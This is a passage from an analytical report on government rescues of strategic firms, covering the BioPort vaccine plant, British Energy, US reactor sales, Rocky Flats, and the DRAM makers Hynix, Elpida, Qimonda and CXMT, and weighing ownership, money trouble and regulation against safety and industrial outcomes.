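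The first round of state money had therefore kept the company open without making the plant acceptable. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (2000), the Pentagon responded in February 2000 by adding almost $12 million, partly to hire technical experts, and returning about $7.4 million that BioPort had already repaid on its advance. In March it told BioPort to stop making vaccine and concentrate on winning approval, and paid to keep the production line ready.

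The Pentagon was also more cautious about its old stock than the sponsor hypothesis suggests. When production stopped in 1998, the plant held 40 lots (batches), and the FDA had already cleared 31 of them. The Pentagon decided to retest those 31, and by April 2000 only 11 were available. Some of the others contained too little preservative, and some had been tested on underweight guinea pigs, which may have invalidated the results.

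This caution left the military short of vaccine. In April 2000 the Pentagon had 273,000 usable doses, less than four months' supply at the 75,000 it was giving each month. CIDRAP's *FDA clears BioPort to distribute anthrax vaccine* reported that the Pentagon cut the programme back that year to the troops at highest risk of exposure. In October an FDA official confirmed to Congress that the agency had still not released any vaccine from the renovated plant (Elengold 2000). Inspectors found more violations that month, including problems in the rooms where staff filled the vials. BioPort closed those rooms in 2001 and hired Hollister-Stier to fill the vials.

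In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and senators, and five people died. The government offered the new vaccine to exposed postal workers and congressional staff, but only as an experimental product, because the FDA had not yet approved it. The agency approved the plant on 27 December. On 31 January 2002, four years after production first stopped, it approved the filling contractor and released three lots (FDA 2002).

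The inspection record suggests real improvement at BioPort, although approval came so soon after the attacks that the FDA might be suspected of giving way to pressure. In December 2001 inspectors listed seven matters needing attention, and BioPort dealt with many of them during the visit. The Institute of Medicine's committee credited work by both the manufacturer and the FDA, and noted the Pentagon's investment and technical help. It also observed that the FDA's standards had risen since 1970, so some of the faults of the 1990s reflected a failure to keep up with new rules rather than a decline in the plant.

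The money hypothesis partly explains what happened at BioPort. Without the Pentagon's money, the company would probably have closed, and it could not have paid for the repairs. But it got most of the 1999 relief before it had fixed the process, and the FDA's refusal gave it a reason to spend the later money on fixing it.

### British Energy's staff cuts

The British government privatised eight nuclear power stations in 1996 as British Energy, which then supplied about a fifth of the electricity in England and Wales and half of Scotland's. The company immediately planned job cuts. In November, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would have to be satisfied with the plans, and passed on the company's assurance that the cuts would "in no way compromise" its commitment to safety (Hansard (1996)). By January 2000 the company had shed just over 1,000 jobs (Hansard (2000)).

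The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate licensed the stations and could attach conditions to the licences. In 1999 its inspectors were worried about poor safety reviews and late modifications, and wondered whether the cuts had caused both. They interviewed more than 250 people at the company's technical centres and its contractors. An American anti-nuclear group, Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), later sent the inspectors' report to US regulators when it challenged a reactor purchase by a firm that British Energy half owned.

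British Energy had cut staff because it expected to have less work, but in the company that ran the English stations, the work had not fallen as planned. Managers filled the gaps with contractors, some of whom had just left the company with severance pay, and the remaining staff had to supervise them as well as do their own jobs. Nobody had worked out the minimum skills the company needed to keep. Several specialist fields had only one expert left, and the Scottish company relied entirely on contractors for some technical roles.

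The company had a procedure meant to prevent this. Before anyone could leave, managers had to meet set conditions, such as training a replacement. The inspectors found that managers had sometimes weakened "provide a trained replacement" to "provide training", a condition with no end date. Managers also sometimes signed the paperwork after the person had gone. Staff were working a lot of overtime and not recording all of it, so the company did not know how much labour its stations needed.

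These are almost textbook failures of safety culture, but the people involved were not careless. The inspectors praised the staff's commitment and gave examples of managers delaying profitable work so that safety projects could finish. They judged that the problems did not threaten the stations' immediate safety but could become serious over the medium to long term, and told British Energy to stop the cuts until it could show that its forecasts of work were reliable. The audit was published in January 2000 with 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*. In August 1999 the inspectorate had also added a condition to every nuclear site licence, giving it control over staffing changes that might affect safety.

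The timing does not fit the money hypothesis well. British Energy cut staff to raise profits, at a time when it was not in financial trouble. *Risk Management* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, says the company "appeared to be prospering" from privatisation to early 2000. The inspectorate then ordered a halt just as electricity prices were collapsing, when the company would have been most tempted to cut jobs.

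State ownership did not prevent workers at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which made and reprocessed nuclear fuel, from falsifying quality checks on fuel pellets. According to edie, the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, told a parliamentary committee that staff cuts, outsourcing and a confusing management structure had created the conditions for the falsification. Williams saw no significant difference between how public and private operators responded to regulation.

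### The rescue of British Energy and the cost of its waste

The government expected its reforms of the electricity market to lower wholesale prices by at least 10 to 15 per cent. Prices fell by about 40 per cent, and British Energy could not cut its costs that far. The company first asked the Department of Trade and Industry for help in spring 2000. It went on paying dividends until July 2002 because it feared that stopping would alarm the stock market.

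The department had no formal right to see the company's books, although it knew that the state would have to deal with the stations and their waste if the company could not. Its advisers first examined the company in early 2002, at the company's invitation, and found it highly vulnerable. The department still decided to wait until the distress was public, partly because European rules limited the aid it could give to firms not yet in difficulty. In the meantime it worked with the nuclear inspectorate on a plan to keep the stations safe if the company became insolvent. A receiver could not simply close them as it could most factories, because a reactor needs cooling and trained staff long after it stops producing power.

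In September 2002 British Energy's directors said they could no longer be sure the company could meet its liabilities, and the government provided a loan facility of up to £410 million. That November the government agreed to further help on condition that the company restructured its finances (National Audit Office, 2006). The restructuring took effect in January 2005. Creditors swapped their claims for new bonds and nearly all the shares, leaving the old shareholders with very little.

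Privatisation had supposedly moved the cost of nuclear waste to the company, and the rescue moved most of the risk back to the state. The government took responsibility for the old spent fuel that BNFL was handling under contract. It also underwrote a Nuclear Liabilities Fund to pay for dismantling the stations and dealing with other waste, according to Hansard's *British Energy*. The company paid the fund a fixed annual sum plus a share of its spare cash, so its payments depended mostly on its profits and very little on the cost of the clean-up. The Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Third Report* put the liability that taxpayers were underwriting at £5.3 billion, after a revaluation raised the estimate by 29 per cent.

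Taxpayers also stood to gain if the company did well. The National Audit Office's *The Restructuring of British Energy* reported that the paper value of the fund's claim on spare cash rose from £2.7 billion to £6.5 billion in the 14 months to February 2006. The French company EDF bought British Energy in January 2009 for £12.5 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The sale of the Government's interest in British Energy* (2010).

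To limit moral hazard, the government said it would use controls and incentives to make British Energy behave as though it still bore the cost of its waste. Those controls could protect the taxpayer, but inspectors had used the site licences to deal with the staff shortages more than two years before the loan. The rescue is therefore weak evidence that state money repaired safety at British Energy. It mainly kept a licensed operator in place and paid for the hazards that would remain whoever ran the stations.

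### American reactors sold to private companies

Electricity deregulation in the United States came close to an experiment on whether private owners neglect safety. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had recovered their approved costs through regulated prices, whereas the new owners sold power at market prices and kept the profits or bore the losses. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

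Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with reactors that were not, before and after the sales. As a hypothetical example, if incidents fell from 1.2 to 0.7 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.2 a year (0.5 minus 0.3). Subtracting the change at the other reactors removes improvements that all the reactors shared, such as those due to new federal rules. The method works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

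Hausman's measures of safety included unplanned events that can shut down a reactor, fires, workers' radiation doses and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety improved after the sales, although a finding of no harm would have been enough to answer the critics. Output rose too. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) links deregulation and consolidation to a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mostly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

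The two results are consistent. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is shut down, so its owner has a strong financial reason to prevent faults that would stop it. The owner has much less financial reason to prevent hazards that do not interrupt production, such as badly stored waste or the slow loss of expertise that worried the British inspectors.

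The measures have limits. Incidents are rare enough for chance to matter. If a group of reactors averages 100 events a year, 10 more or fewer in a given year is normal, and if it averages four fires, two more or fewer is normal. None of the measures captures a serious accident, because no American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. Enforcement actions also depend on how strict inspectors are, so if inspectors had been more lenient with the new owners, safety would have seemed to improve even if it had not.

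The sales also put many reactors under large operators that spread their methods across them, so the gains may have come more from experienced management than from private ownership. The reactors sold were also ones that companies wanted to buy. Hausman (2014) warned in a summary for general readers that some ageing plants might face longer-run profitability problems. The results are therefore good evidence that a profitable owner can run reactors safely under a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but much weaker evidence about an owner that is running out of money.

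### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such authority over the plants that made nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1977 the Department of Energy, owned the plants, set their production targets, wrote most of their safety rules and checked whether their contractors followed them. The plants were secret and had no commercial market to fail in, and spending on weapons production rose in the 1980s.

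Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, began making the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons in 1952. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and serious fires broke out at the plant in 1957 and 1969. After the 1969 fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. Officials then explained that most of it came from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked in an outdoor storage yard. Nearby residents learned of the leak because outsiders had taken samples.

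Environmental laws gradually gave outsiders more power over the weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the department's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. On 6 June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. Its operator, Rockwell International, sued the department that September, saying it could not carry out its contract without breaking the waste laws. The department stopped plutonium production at Rocky Flats in late 1989 and never restarted it. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

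In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at the weapons plants. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It is weaker than the FDA or the British inspectorate because it cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but its creation meant that the Energy Department was no longer the only judge of its own safety.

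Rocky Flats supports the sponsor hypothesis more clearly than any other case here. The state needed the plant's plutonium cores, had no other source of them, and tolerated practices that later turned out to be crimes. However, the case doesn't isolate the effect of that dependence, because secrecy, wartime habits, an unusually dangerous material and the lack of an outside regulator may also have contributed. A civilian power station differs from Rocky Flats in all these ways.

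### Weighing the three hypotheses

| Plant or firm | Owner | Money trouble when the lapses arose | Outside safety regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lansing vaccine plant, early 1990s | State of Michigan | Small losses | FDA, with no access to the production room until 1993 | Filter changes that the FDA did not know about |
| BioPort, 1998–2002 | Private | Severe | FDA, with full access | No sales from the renovated plant until it met the standard |
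| British Energy, 1996–99 | Private | None | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate | Excessive staff cuts, then an order to stop |
| BNFL, 1990s | British state | Pressure to cut costs | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate | Falsified quality checks |
| US reactors after their sale | Private | None | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Improved safety |
| Rocky Flats, to 1989 | US government | None | None with full authority | Fires, contamination and crimes |

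Neither ownership nor financial trouble explains the safety lapses, which occurred under public and private owners and in rich and poor firms. Independent regulation explains the results better, though BNFL had the same inspectorate as British Energy and its staff still falsified records. An independent regulator evidently does not prevent every lapse, but it can find one and make the firm correct it. Correction took months at British Energy and decades at Rocky Flats.

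A regulator needs access and information as well as formal independence. In 1990 the FDA was independent of the Pentagon, but it could not enter the room where the vaccine was made and did not know what the Pentagon's scientists had found. A state sponsor often learns about a plant's problems before the regulator does, because it pays for the work and tests the product. Unless someone requires the sponsor to share what it knows, the people who know most about the problems after a rescue may have the least reason to report them.

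A regulator can also be only partly independent. The British inspectorate was part of the Health and Safety Executive, but the department that answered to Parliament for nuclear safety also ran electricity policy, oversaw BNFL and was responsible for the risk that British Energy's liabilities would return to the taxpayer. The inspectors still told British Energy to stop cutting staff. If the company had been seeking a rescue at the time, that department might have wanted them to do so less publicly.

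The sponsor hypothesis and the regulator hypothesis predict the same result when nobody outside the sponsor can inspect a plant, so Rocky Flats doesn't help distinguish them. Their predictions differ when a sponsor in urgent need faces an independent regulator. The only such case here is BioPort after 1997, where the regulator prevailed. The Pentagon's extra tests suggest that it was not simply tolerating lapses, but it was also under scrutiny from Congress, which was holding hearings, and some service members were leaving the forces or risking punishment to avoid the vaccine. A sponsor with a secret product might have behaved differently.

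The FDA could also refuse without intolerable consequences, because the Pentagon still had some old vaccine and could limit the programme to the troops most at risk while BioPort made repairs. Even so, the agency had never carried out its 1997 threat to revoke the licences of the country's only producer. Inspectors are in a much weaker position when a refusal would stop a supply the state cannot do without for even a few weeks.

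## International competition: three memory-chip makers

The anthrax vaccine had one American producer, so the Pentagon could not buy it elsewhere. By contrast, several companies in different countries make memory chips. Their products are nearly identical and buyers can switch between them, so a government that keeps a loss-making producer alive hurts that producer's rivals abroad.

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM) holds the data a computer is working on, in phones, servers and guided weapons. Between 2001 and 2009, three large DRAM makers ran out of money. Creditor banks, several of them partly state-owned, kept Hynix of South Korea going. Japan put a limited sum into Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in January 2009 after rescue talks failed. The three sold the same product on one world market, so they are easier to compare with each other than Iridium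 and Rolls-Royce are, though they ran out of money in different years and owed different amounts.

DRAM makers tend to lose money at the same time. A factory costs billions and has to run day and night to pay for itself, so when demand drops, no company wants to cut output first, and prices collapse. According to The Shashi's *Elpida Memory*, a company history, a one-gigabit chip that had sold for $6 was selling for less than 60 cents by December 2008. That was below the production cost of even Samsung, the market leader.

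### Hynix and its banks

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the South Korean government restructured the country's industrial groups, and in 1999 Hyundai Electronics took over LG Semiconductor. The takeover almost doubled the debt of Hyundai Electronics, which was later renamed Hynix. The company lost more than 2 trillion won in 2000, a good year for other DRAM makers, and ended that year owing 8 trillion won, or roughly $6 billion. Its lenders then helped it in five rounds, which Hwang describes in *Entrusted or Directed Subsidies in WTO Disputes*.

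| Date | What the lenders did |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | Ten banks lent 800 billion won |
| January 2001 | The state export insurer backed another $600 million of export credit, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank took over 80 per cent of Hynix's maturing bonds, most of them for resale |
| May 2001 | The banks postponed repayments and agreed to buy 1 trillion won of bonds convertible into shares, provided that Hynix also raised money abroad |
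| October 2001 | The banks swapped 3 trillion won of debt for shares, made a new loan and postponed repayments to the end of 2004 |
| December 2002 | The banks swapped another 1.86 trillion won of debt for shares and postponed 3.29 trillion won to December 2006 |

Hwang puts the new loan of October 2001 at 1 trillion won, while the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 708/2003* (2003) lists a loan of 658 billion won. The two swaps came to almost 4.9 trillion won, about three-fifths of what Hynix owed at the end of 2000. Before the second swap, a write-down left shareholders with one share for every 21 they had held. The old owners lost nearly everything, much as they would have in bankruptcy court, but the creditors ran the process themselves and the factories never stopped operating.

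Formally, a council of creditors made the decisions. Votes were weighted by the size of each lender's loans, and a plan needed 75 per cent to pass. The creditors also tried to sell the company. In early 2002 Micron, an American DRAM maker, offered $3.4 billion for the memory business, but Hynix's board turned the offer down that spring. Micron then asked the US government to investigate the rescue.

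The main question in the trade disputes that followed was how freely the banks had voted. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 320/2008* (2008) found that the government held more than 20 per cent of the shares in creditors with at least three-quarters of the votes. Regulators also pressured banks directly. According to the Council's *Council Regulation (EC) No 584/2006* (2006), when KorAm Bank decided not to buy Hynix's bonds, a financial supervision official said, "If KorAm does not honour the agreement, we will not forgive the bank," and threatened a tighter audit. KorAm gave way.

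The Council also cited evidence that the government had told officials to discuss Hynix only orally, so that later investigators would find no trace. If so, foreign scrutiny made the rescue more secretive. Korea's finance ministry said only that it did not always keep records of meetings.

The EU was not neutral, since its producers had brought the complaint. But its investigators read the banks' internal papers, which are hard to reconcile with an ordinary lending decision. In December 2002 every creditor rated Hynix as in default, and most had written off 80 to 90 per cent of its debt. One of Hynix's advisers had called it "technically bankrupt" that September.

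The banks may still have had a commercial reason to go on. A bank that has written off 85 of every 100 it lent gives up a claim worth only 15 when it swaps the loan for shares, and it gains if chip prices recover. This is the position of the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Hynix, now called SK hynix, became profitable, and the creditors later sold their shares at a considerable profit. An April 2008 company statement quoted an executive who said there had been "no government interference, just a wise business decision".

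The Council replied that the banks were in that position only because the state had pushed them into the 2001 rescue. That is true of the 2001 rounds only where the state had directed the banks, which turned out to be hard to prove. The Council also said, rightly, that a later recovery could not justify a loan that looked hopeless when the banks made it.

### Anti-subsidy duties

A countervailing duty is an extra import tax meant to offset a foreign subsidy. The US, the EU and Japan each imposed one on Hynix after its competitors complained.

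| | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Micron | Infineon, supported by Micron | Elpida and Micron's Japanese arm |
| First full duty | 44.29% (August 2003) | 34.8% (August 2003) | 27.2% (January 2006) |
| Later rates | 58.11% (2006), 31.86% (2007), 23.78% (2008) | 32.9% (April 2006) | 9.1% (September 2008) |
| Duty ended | August 2008 | End of 2007 | April 2009 |

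Samsung, also a Korean company, avoided the duties. US investigators found that subsidies were worth 0.04 per cent of its sales, according to *United States* (2005), a World Trade Organization appeal ruling. The duties were therefore a response to one company's rescue rather than to South Korean industrial policy in general.

The duty rates fell partly because investigators spread the value of each subsidy over several years, five in the EU's case, so the duty shrank as time passed after the rescue. Japan's duty came more than four years after the first rescue round.

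The duties also applied only to chips made in South Korea. Hynix set up a factory in Wuxi, China, in 2006, and by 2012 the factory made half of the company's DRAM. Hwang presents the move as a way to diversify production while the duties were in force, though China's growing electronics industry would have been a good reason to build there anyway. The duties were meant to protect American, European and Japanese producers, but they probably also helped bring an advanced chip factory to China.

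### What the WTO decided about the banks

Under WTO rules, a government may impose such a duty only against a subsidy. A subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or public body that benefits particular firms. A private bank's loan counts if the government "entrusts or directs" the bank to make it. South Korea challenged all three duties, arguing that the banks had made their own decisions.

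In the American case, a panel ruled in February 2005 that the US had not shown that the state directed the private creditors. Four months later, on appeal, the Appellate Body overturned that ruling because the panel had assessed each piece of evidence separately, when investigators were entitled to draw a conclusion from all of it together. The Appellate Body cannot send a case back to a panel, so nobody ruled on whether the American evidence was good enough, and the duty stayed.

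The EU case produced clearer answers. USTR's *Countervailing Measures on Dynamic Random Access Memory Chips from Korea*, an official American summary, says the panel accepted three of the five programmes as subsidies, namely the export guarantee, the bond programme and the October 2001 package. The panel found that the state had directed one bank to join the December 2000 loan, but that the EU had not shown the loan was better than Hynix could have got elsewhere. The May 2001 bond purchase was "a close case", with too little evidence that the state had directed the private banks. Even an official's recorded threat to KorAm over those bonds did not prove that the state had directed the other banks.

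The panel also rejected the EU's arithmetic, which had treated loans as if they were gifts. To work out the benefit properly, the Commission had to estimate what a private lender would have charged a company in Hynix's condition. It used Moody's data showing that 34.34 per cent of the weakest-rated companies defaulted within a year in 2001, against 0.13 per cent of sound ones, and an ordinary dollar interest rate of 6.922 per cent. A lender who gets nothing back after a default needs a rate *r* that satisfies

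(1 − 0.3434) × (1 + *r*) = (1 − 0.0013) × 1.06922,

which makes *r* about 63 per cent. Hynix had paid 8.33 per cent. The Commission kept its original, smaller figure for this measure, since the new method would have raised the duty. The method does assume that lenders recover nothing. If they recovered half of what they were owed, the rate would be about 29 per cent, still more than three times what Hynix paid.

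In the Japanese case, a panel found in July 2007 that the state had directed the October 2001 round, but that Japan had not shown this for the December 2002 round. It also found that the benefit of the 2001 round had ended in 2005, so Japan could not impose a duty for it in 2006. The Appellate Body upheld the finding on the 2001 benefit but rejected the panel's reasoning on December 2002, again because of how the panel had handled the evidence. Japan then cut the duty by two-thirds.

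Together, the rulings mean that a government cannot avoid the rules by having banks carry out a rescue, but a rival has to prove that the government directed the banks in each round. The rulings are weaker on harm. DRAM prices had collapsed for every producer in 2001, and the panel in the EU case found that the Commission had not separated the injury caused by Hynix from that caused by falling demand and too many factories. Prusa, in *US*, identifies the same problem as one of two main issues in the American case, and the US did not appeal the panel's ruling on it.

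### Elpida's limited rescue

Elpida, one of the companies that had complained about Hynix, received state money two months after Japan dropped its duty. The Japanese government had encouraged NEC and Hitachi to combine their DRAM businesses as Elpida in 1999. In the year to March 2009, the company lost 178.9 billion yen on revenue of 331 billion, and its debts reached 495 billion.

The trade minister, Toshihiro Nikai, justified the rescue by saying that Elpida was Japan's only DRAM maker and that a secure supply mattered to Japanese industry, according to *Japan Offers $1.7 Billion Bailout for Chip Maker* (2009). The first claim was true and the second was reasonable, but Japanese manufacturers could also buy from Samsung, Hynix and Micron. In the terms used earlier for Iridium, the state needed DRAM but had substitutes for Elpida's supply.

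On 30 June 2009 Elpida became the first ordinary company to qualify for state investment under a revised industrial law. The announced package came to 160 billion yen. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of Elpida's shares, and the rest was loans, mostly from private banks. *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival* reports that the government agreed to bear 80 per cent of any loss on state investments made under the law.

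Hynix's creditors had cancelled most of its debt, while Elpida's rescue added share capital worth 6 per cent of its debt, and then more debt. The Shashi's *Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)* sets out the argument that the sum was too small to give any bank a strong interest in the company's survival, whereas a bank with ¥100bn at risk could not have let it fail. But according to the same account, a larger sum would probably not have saved Elpida, because almost every DRAM maker except Samsung depended on support from its government or its banks, and more aid would only have kept Elpida competing for longer. The plan the government approved also included an alliance with Taiwanese producers, which never happened.

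Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012, saying it would soon run out of cash. The Associated Press's *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy* (2012) reported that the company blamed low prices, the strong yen and floods in Thailand, which had disrupted production of hard drives and therefore of computers that use DRAM. That July, Micron agreed to pay $750 million for the shares and $1.75 billion to creditors over seven years without interest, according to 451 Research's *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market*. Even if all $2.5 billion reached the creditors, it would cover less than half of the $5.6 billion Elpida owed.

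Some bondholders proposed a rival plan, but the Tokyo District Court approved the sale to Micron in February 2013. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that the purchase roughly doubled Micron's share of the DRAM market. Micron got the whole company, including its patents, and still makes DRAM at Elpida's main factory in Hiroshima, which it has since expanded with the Japanese government's help. Japan lost control of its last DRAM maker but kept the factory and many of the skilled jobs.

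### Qimonda's failed talks

Infineon, the German chipmaker that had complained about Hynix in 2002, now held 77.5 per cent of Qimonda's shares. Qimonda employed more than 12,000 people, including 3,200 in Dresden and 1,800 in Porto, according to WSWS's *Insolvency of German microchip manufacturer threatens 12,000 jobs* (2009).

On 21 December 2008 Qimonda announced 325 million euros of loans. The German state of Saxony would lend 150 million, a Portuguese bank 100 million and Infineon 75 million. According to CDRinfo's *Qimonda Arranges Euro 325 Million Rescue Loan* (2008), the money was meant to bring a new chip design called Buried Wordline into production. IndustryWeek reported that the federal government and Saxony would guarantee another 280 million if Qimonda raised the rest.

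Qimonda seems not to have received the 325 million, although DW's *Qimonda Insolvency* (2009) said it had. Infineon's *Qimonda commences insolvency proceedings* (2009), issued on 23 January, the day Qimonda filed for insolvency, says the parties had agreed only in principle and that their positions had "proven irreconcilable". Prices had fallen further since December, and Qimonda now needed about 300 million more. Saxony refused to increase its share, and talks with the federal government failed. The Local's *Qimonda files for insolvency protection* (2009) cited reports that the company could not present a convincing plan for survival.

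Qimonda had several potential funders, and each could refuse to go first. Saxony was worried about what a closure would do to Dresden, Portugal about Porto, and Infineon about its own losses. Dewatripont and Maskin would predict that such a group is better than a single funder at stopping a doubtful project. Qimonda may not have been a doubtful project, though, because its new design later proved good.

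No buyer took the whole business, and DRAM production in Germany ended. In April about 2,500 employees moved to a transfer agency that was meant to help them find other work. Infineon later bought the Dresden plant to make a different type of chip, and the Porto plant continued as a packaging company, partly owned by the Portuguese state.

### From Dresden to Hefei

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, later built on Qimonda's technology. It was founded in Hefei in 2016 and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The evidence is strong that CXMT drew on Qimonda's patents, fairly good that it drew on former Qimonda staff, and weaker that it drew on Qimonda's technical files.

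Infineon sold more than 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 to Polaris, a subsidiary of the Canadian licensing company WiLAN, according to Evertiq's *WiLAN acquires Qimonda patent portfolio from Infineon*. The price was about 30 million euros. WiLAN and CXMT jointly announced in December 2019 that CXMT had licensed many of these DRAM patents and agreed to buy some of them (WiLAN, 2019). The agreement settles the question of legal rights, though the companies kept the terms, including the payment, confidential.

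The licence probably explains little about how CXMT learned to make chips. Patents are public, so anyone could have read Qimonda's long before 2019. Three days before the licence was announced, Shilov (2019) reported in *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* that CXMT had already started production. CXMT therefore had the know-how before the licence protected it from lawsuits.

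*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT's leaders once said publicly that they had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish who supplied the files or on what terms. There is better evidence about the people who brought Qimonda's expertise to CXMT. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in development at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, joined CXMT as a consultant. He had run the work on the type of cell that CXMT now makes, and could explain which of Qimonda's choices to keep. Qimonda also had 400 to 500 engineers at a research centre in Xi'an. The centre went to another Chinese company, Tsinghua Unigroup, but Wang and colleagues say that some of its engineers' skills reached CXMT.

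CXMT developed its design from Qimonda's Buried Wordline, which Saxony's loan would have paid to put into production. Buried Wordline places a transistor's control line in a trench below the surface of the chip, which makes the memory cells smaller and reduces leakage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now use the same principle.

CXMT also drew on sources other than the German firm Qimonda. It licensed patents from the American firm Rambus, its head of future technology had worked at Micron, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Hefei's city investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan, and CXMT had lost a total of 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025. Without the city's money, Qimonda's designs would probably have stayed out of production, as they had for seven years.

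A rescued firm can also lose know-how. Hynix's creditors saved its DRAM business partly by selling its other technology businesses during the restructuring, including its display business, Hydis, which went to the Chinese company BOE. The EU investigated whether South Korean banks had lent BOE the money for the purchase on favourable terms. BOE is now the world's leading maker of display panels, although it also had other sources of technology and, like CXMT, large investments from Hefei.

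### Did the rescue pay?

SK Hynix's results in 2026 make its rescue look like a very good investment. SK Hynix is a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that feed data to AI processors. Its operating profit for July to September was 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion), 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). That is 17 times the debt its creditors swapped for shares. If that debt had earned 6.5 per cent interest since the swaps, it would have grown to only about 22 trillion won.

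But other DRAM makers are earning similar margins, whatever their history. Wang and colleagues give these figures:

| Company | DRAM revenue, 2025 | Operating margin, first quarter of 2026 | Earlier finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.3 billion | 81% | No rescue |
| SK Hynix | $52.1 billion | 73% | Creditor rescue |
| Micron | $37.2 billion | 84% | No rescue, bought Elpida |
| CXMT | $8.6 billion | 70% | City funding from the start |

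The cause is a memory shortage driven by demand from AI data centres. In the first quarter, CXMT's average prices rose by 57 per cent while its shipments rose by only 11 per cent. CXMT earned a 70 per cent margin although its chips cost over 30 per cent more to make than its rivals'. In July it became the most valuable company listed in mainland China, worth about 3.2 trillion yuan on its first day of trading, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). Profits made during a shortage are weak evidence of which firms deserved rescue in a downturn.

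Exchange rates also favoured Hynix over Elpida. DRAM makers sell in dollars but pay most of their staff in local currency. A dollar of sales brought Elpida about 118 yen in 2007 and 80 yen in 2011, a fall of almost a third. Over the same years the won weakened, so a dollar brought Hynix about 19 per cent more won. Even with equal management and equal aid, Elpida would have been at a large disadvantage. Elpida also went bankrupt shortly before prices recovered. Micron lost $1.03 billion in its 2012 financial year and made $1.19 billion in the next.

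Some of the credit belongs to SK Telecom, part of one of South Korea's largest business groups, which bought 21 per cent of Hynix's shares and took control in 2012. Hynix brought out its first high-bandwidth memory the following year, about a decade after the last of the five rescue rounds. The creditors made that product possible by keeping the company alive, but they could not have foreseen it, and they might equally have sold to an owner that spent less on research.

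There is also a selection problem, because people cite Hynix because it survived. Suppose three governments each spend 5 on a rescue, and two get nothing back while the third gets 12. Anyone who studies only the third will see a profit of 7, although together the three have lost 3. Elpida's rescue failed. In early 2009 Taiwan planned 200 billion Taiwan dollars (about $6 billion) of support for its own makers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for Memory Makers*. Taiwan has no DRAM maker of Samsung's or Hynix's size today. The rescue of 2001 and 2002 had not made Hynix self-sufficient either, since its main shareholders offered it 500 billion won that same winter of 2009 and again postponed repayment of its debts.

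The benefit to South Korea also depends on what would have happened without the rescue. If Micron had bought Hynix's memory business in 2002, it would probably have kept the factories running, as it later did in Hiroshima, and the profits would have gone to American shareholders. Because South Korea already had Samsung, the rescue did more to keep a second large DRAM maker under South Korean ownership than to preserve the country's ability to make DRAM.

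Germany's loss was more complete than Japan's, seemingly because only Elpida found a buyer that wanted its factories, staff and designs together. A court also kept Elpida running until the sale. Qimonda went on sale at the bottom of a financial crisis, when no competitor had cash to spare, and its plants, patents and engineers went to different places. A loan to keep Qimonda open for a year might have been enough to find a single buyer, and would have cost far less than Hynix's rescue, but nobody offered such a loan on terms all the parties could accept.

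## When a rival state pays: the Soviet weapons complex

Qimonda's failure sent patents and engineers to a competitor. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, there was a risk that specialists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would leave too. In response, the United States and its allies paid their former enemy's scientists and helped secure its nuclear sites.

This stretches the idea of a rescue, because the foreign governments neither owned the weapons institutes nor wanted their products. They wanted people and material to stay where they were while the weapons work shrank. It is hard to tell whether such a programme worked or was unnecessary, because in both cases the people and material stay in place.

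### What might have left

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* estimated that Russia and the other new states had inherited about 650 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms that would attract thieves. The Soviet system for guarding both materials had broken down, and one bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium.

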